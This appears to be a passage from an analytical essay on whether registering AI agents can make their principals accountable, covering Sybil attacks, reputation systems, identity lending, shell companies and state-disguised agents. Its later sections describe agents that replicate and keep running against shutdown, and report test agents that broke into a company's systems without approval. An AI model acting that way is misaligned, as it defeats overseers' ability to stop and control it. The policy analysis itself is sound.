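A tanker that changes its name and flag after every sanctions listing still has the same hull, but a fraudster's agents have nothing so permanent. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an average of about 88 agents each. Running 88 agents isn't fraud, but anyone who counted agents to learn how many people held an opinion would greatly overestimate the number.

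In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur proved that, except under unrealistic conditions, a large network without a trusted authority cannot rule out one participant posing as many. Participants in such a network can only test strangers directly or rely on others to vouch for them.

A direct test has to be a task that one computer cannot do for two identities at once. Suppose a marketplace gives every applicant a minute to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop a minute. A fraudster with as much computing power as 500 laptops can obtain 500 identities. If the marketplace tests applicants one after another, a fraudster with one laptop can obtain any number of identities, because the laptop is free again after each puzzle.

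Vouching has the same weakness. If the marketplace accepts anybody for whom ten members vouch, a fraudster who has ten identities can use them to vouch for as many more as they like. Even a fraudster with one laptop benefits if members carry out their tests at different times. Among 1,000 honest members, the fraudster can show a different identity to each group of ten, and each identity collects the ten vouchers it needs:

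1,000 / 10 = 100 identities

To prevent this, participants would need nearly equal computing power, everyone would have to test all identities at the same moment, and each identity would need more vouchers than there are dishonest or faulty participants. Douceur considered this unrealistic for any large network. It is even less realistic for agents, because one may run on a laptop and another in a data centre.

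The proof is a good argument for having a registry, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that the authority gives each party only one identity. Douceur also warned that some systems depend on an authority without acknowledging it. For example, a system that identifies computers by keys built into their hardware relies on whoever issues those keys. Drake's registry would likewise rely on chip manufacturers.

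### The cost of free new identities

A marketplace could register anybody and rely on reputation to expose cheats. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes the harm this causes when a new identity is free.

In their model, traders meet in random pairs and can see the record of each other's current identifier. If both deal honestly, each gains 1 point. If one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything.

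A trader with a permanent identifier who cheats gains an extra point in that deal but faces punishment in the next. If new identifiers are free and the other traders welcome newcomers, a cheat can return under a new identifier each round and collect 2 points every time without being punished.

The traders can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer deals honestly with an established trader, who cheats, so the newcomer loses 1 point instead of gaining 1. Starting again therefore leaves a trader 2 points worse off, which outweighs the 1 extra point from cheating, so a good record becomes worth keeping. But honest newcomers lose those 2 points as well, and the two traders together gain only 1 point, compared with 2 from an honest deal.

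Established traders don't have to do this every time, only often enough to deter cheats. If a share α of traders leaves in each round and newcomers replace them, the average gain per trader in each round is

1 − α/(2 − α)

With α at 10%, this is about 0.95, so the traders lose roughly 5% of what they could have gained if everyone were honest. At 20% they lose 11%. Friedman and Resnick proved that, for α below 30%, no other stable arrangement does significantly better in a large market where people occasionally make mistakes. Many agents' identifiers may last for only one or two deals, leaving very little time to build a reputation.

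An entry fee could replace the dues, but it hurts poor traders more than rich ones. In one example, a wealthy trader minds losing a given sum a hundredth as much as a poor one does. The fee would have to exceed 100 to outweigh the 1 point the wealthy trader gains by cheating. A trader gains only about 10 points from ten rounds of honest dealing, so a poor trader would never pay it. In the same way, a registration fee high enough to deter an organised fraudster might exclude the café.

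Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that gives each person only one identifier per marketplace. The intermediary can certify the identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic method that resembles signing a sealed envelope so that carbon paper inside copies the signature onto the document. The marketplace could then exclude a swindler for good without learning the swindler's name. Because nobody else could learn the name either, a victim who wanted to sue would be better served by Hadfield and colleagues' registry, which can look up the principal. Both designs need somebody to check that the same person doesn't apply twice.

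### Limiting what false identities can gain

Some reputation systems are designed on the assumption that false identities will get in. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no "symmetric" reputation score, which treats all identities alike, can withstand a Sybil attack, although some asymmetric ones can. An asymmetric score can start from the sellers that a particular buyer already trusts. Praise from a thousand strangers then adds nothing to a seller's score if those strangers are connected only to one another.

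*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested scores of this kind on 66 million payments that agents made over 157 days. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method based on similarities between customers. The payments averaged only about nine cents, for a total of $6.1 million, so a good score might be a poor guide to whether a seller can be trusted with $50,000.

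*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) instead limits the losses that false identities can cause. Participants decide how much trust to extend to one another, and every payment reserves part of that amount. Creating more false identities doesn't increase the total, and in tests with up to 10,000 of them, losses stayed within the limit. Neither system can do much for an honest new shop that no trusted party knows yet, because it looks the same as a false one.

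### Lending an identity

Even a perfect rule of one identity per person fails if people lend their identities. Chan and colleagues concede that a register cannot fully prevent this. Someone can also use their own ID to buy a product for a person the shop would refuse, much as an adult might buy alcohol for a teenager.

They expect some people to hesitate, because the borrower could permanently damage the lender's reputation. That risk is a good deterrent for the café owner, who needs to order beans again next week, but a weak one for somebody who never uses an agent and would welcome $50.

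The law could make lenders pay for whatever the borrower's agent does. This would discourage people with savings, but a fraudster would look for people who have none. A registry could also watch for a principal whose agents suddenly start to behave differently, although an honest customer who has just bought better software would look much the same. Neither measure would catch someone who occasionally lends to a friend, so a registry can hope to prevent only large-scale lending.

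### A company behind shells and a lax registry

At sea, a tanker's owner can evade identification by moving the ship from one undemanding flag to another and holding it through a company that exists only on paper. Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that existing technical standards for agents do not address this kind of evasion. The standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that permission was validly granted.

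Blycha and colleagues propose a register that would link every agent to at least one identified legal person, with software that would check the agent's legal authority as it acted. This would make it much harder for an owner to deny any connection with an agent. But the legal person could be a shell company, in which case the register could identify it correctly and the victim would still have nobody worth suing. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and a formal threat model as an open question.

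A good registry might expel the company once it learned the truth, but Reid and colleagues warn that without a central service there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might accept the old credential. Credentials that expire quickly reduce the problem, but they don't suit agents that run for months. A bond like the one Werbach proposes could still pay the victim.

### A state that exempts or disguises its agents

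A state can exempt its agents from registration, as the United States exempts some military flights from ADS-B. It can also have a registry it controls issue a genuine credential to an invented company. A foreign website could not tell this company from a real one, because the registry would confirm every detail.

States already have a use for such agents. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a report that Anthropic placed about six engineers with the US National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations with AI. An agency that breaks into foreign computers has an obvious reason to hide its involvement, though the account does not show that the agents used false identities.

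Blycha and colleagues discuss an accountable officer for military agents, and acknowledge that defence use is a limit of their design. The officer would answer to their own government, which may have ordered the agent's operation. Outside audits, like those planned for military flights without ADS-B, could restrain a government that overuses an exemption at home, but would do little to protect its targets abroad.

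Foreign websites could refuse all credentials from a registry that helped to disguise a state's agents. But they would first have to discover the deception, and refusing the credentials would also shut out the registry's honest customers, as happened to the customers of DigiNotar.

### An agent with no human operator

The closest parallel at sea to an agent with no operator is a derelict ship that drifts after its crew has left. Unlike the ship, which has no way to refuel, the agent might earn enough to keep itself running.

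Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe how an agent could become independent by stages. At first a sponsor pays for its computers and can stop it at any time. It becomes self-funding when its expected revenue, E[R], at least covers its operating costs, C:

E[R] ≥ C

The company that hosts an agent can switch it off, but an agent that can start copies with other hosts persists if new copies appear faster than people remove them. A fully self-sovereign agent can also change its own methods when hosts or markets change.

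In April 2026, Qu and colleagues concluded that no such agent fully existed, partly because agents earned too little and made too many mistakes in long tasks. Agents have improved since the 2025 test their paper cited, in which the best system completed only 2.5% of freelance projects.

Partial examples of self-sustaining agents already exist. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents hold their own digital wallets, issue cryptocurrency tokens to pay their costs and create successors. Some died out and others survived. Hardware can also let an agent generate keys that nobody else can extract, not even the person who launched it. If that person dies, the agent may keep running while a register still lists them as its principal. Qu and colleagues consider today's examples fragile because most rely on one source of income.

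Evidence on whether AI models can copy themselves has changed quickly. Black, Stickland and colleagues had earlier tested five leading models with RepliBench, a set of tests, and found that none yet posed a credible threat of copying itself. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman estimated in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be only months away from doing so without a data centre, which would leave no central point to shut off. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests were simplified and left out some security steps, so they don't show how such a system would fare against real defences.

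An agent can also act without a person's approval and still have an operator. OpenAI's test agents did so when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and California sued the company on November 16. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A register would add little to that case, because the agents are already known to be OpenAI's.

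Qu and colleagues point out that legal penalties assume an owner to deter. One alternative is to give the agent a limited legal personality, so that a court could fine it or order it to carry insurance. They worry that people would use this to shift blame onto software, so they would let courts freeze the agent's money while also holding liable anyone who materially helped to launch it or benefited from its launch. But freezing a wallet is harder than freezing a bank account, because whoever holds the key controls the money.

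*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) would give an untraceable agent to the first person who gains access to it and takes custody, much as the law rewards people who salvage abandoned ships. The new owner would take the place of the missing principal. Few people would volunteer to own an agent that caused more damage than it earned, so the paper also suggests bounties for dealing with harmful agents. However, someone might release a harmful agent to collect the bounty.

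Such agents could also register under their own identifiers. Shops could then deal with the agents that obeyed the law and refuse the others, whereas a complete ban might leave crime as the agents' only source of income. But an agent that can copy itself can register again after a shop refuses it. Because no person is behind the agent, a registry could not apply a limit of one identity per person and would have to rely on fees, bonds or dues for newcomers.

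Prevention is easier while an agent still has an operator. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations limit their agents' money, computing power and number of copies. They also warn that copies may keep running after an organisation believes it has shut them down. These copies' actions could still be traced to the organisation, so a registry should keep an agent's entry after the operator reports that it has stopped.

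### The argument for registration, premise by premise

The case for registration depends on people taking more care with their agents if they have to answer for the damage. That argument has five premises, and each of the six parties makes at least one false.

| Premise | Who makes it false |
|---|---|
| 1. Somebody notices the damage and connects it with an agent. | An honest operator whose agent leaves no obvious trace; a state that spies successfully |
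| 2. The agent has shown a registered identifier. | A state that exempts its agents; an agent with no operator that never registered; a fraudster, where registration is optional |
| 3. The agent was acting for the principal to whom the identifier belongs. | An outsider who hijacks the agent; a fraudster who borrows an identity |
| 4. The entry leads to the people who control the agent. | A company behind shells; a state that invents a company; an agent with no operator |
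| 5. Those people stand to lose more than they gain. | A fraudster who can replace an identity cheaply; a company that keeps its assets elsewhere; a state that its own courts will not punish |
| Conclusion: the people who control agents have good reason to prevent damage. | |

The conclusion follows for an agent only if all five premises are true of it. For honest operators, the first premise is usually the weakest, and better logs and monitoring can strengthen it. When the third is false, the identifier leads to the wrong person, but spending limits and short-lived permissions still reduce the harm. Verifying owners and requiring bonds makes the fourth and fifth true more often for companies and fraudsters, but it also burdens honest newcomers. No improvement to the register can make the fourth true of an agent that nobody controls. A bond or a frozen wallet might still compensate that agent's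 victims, but nobody would be held responsible for the harm.
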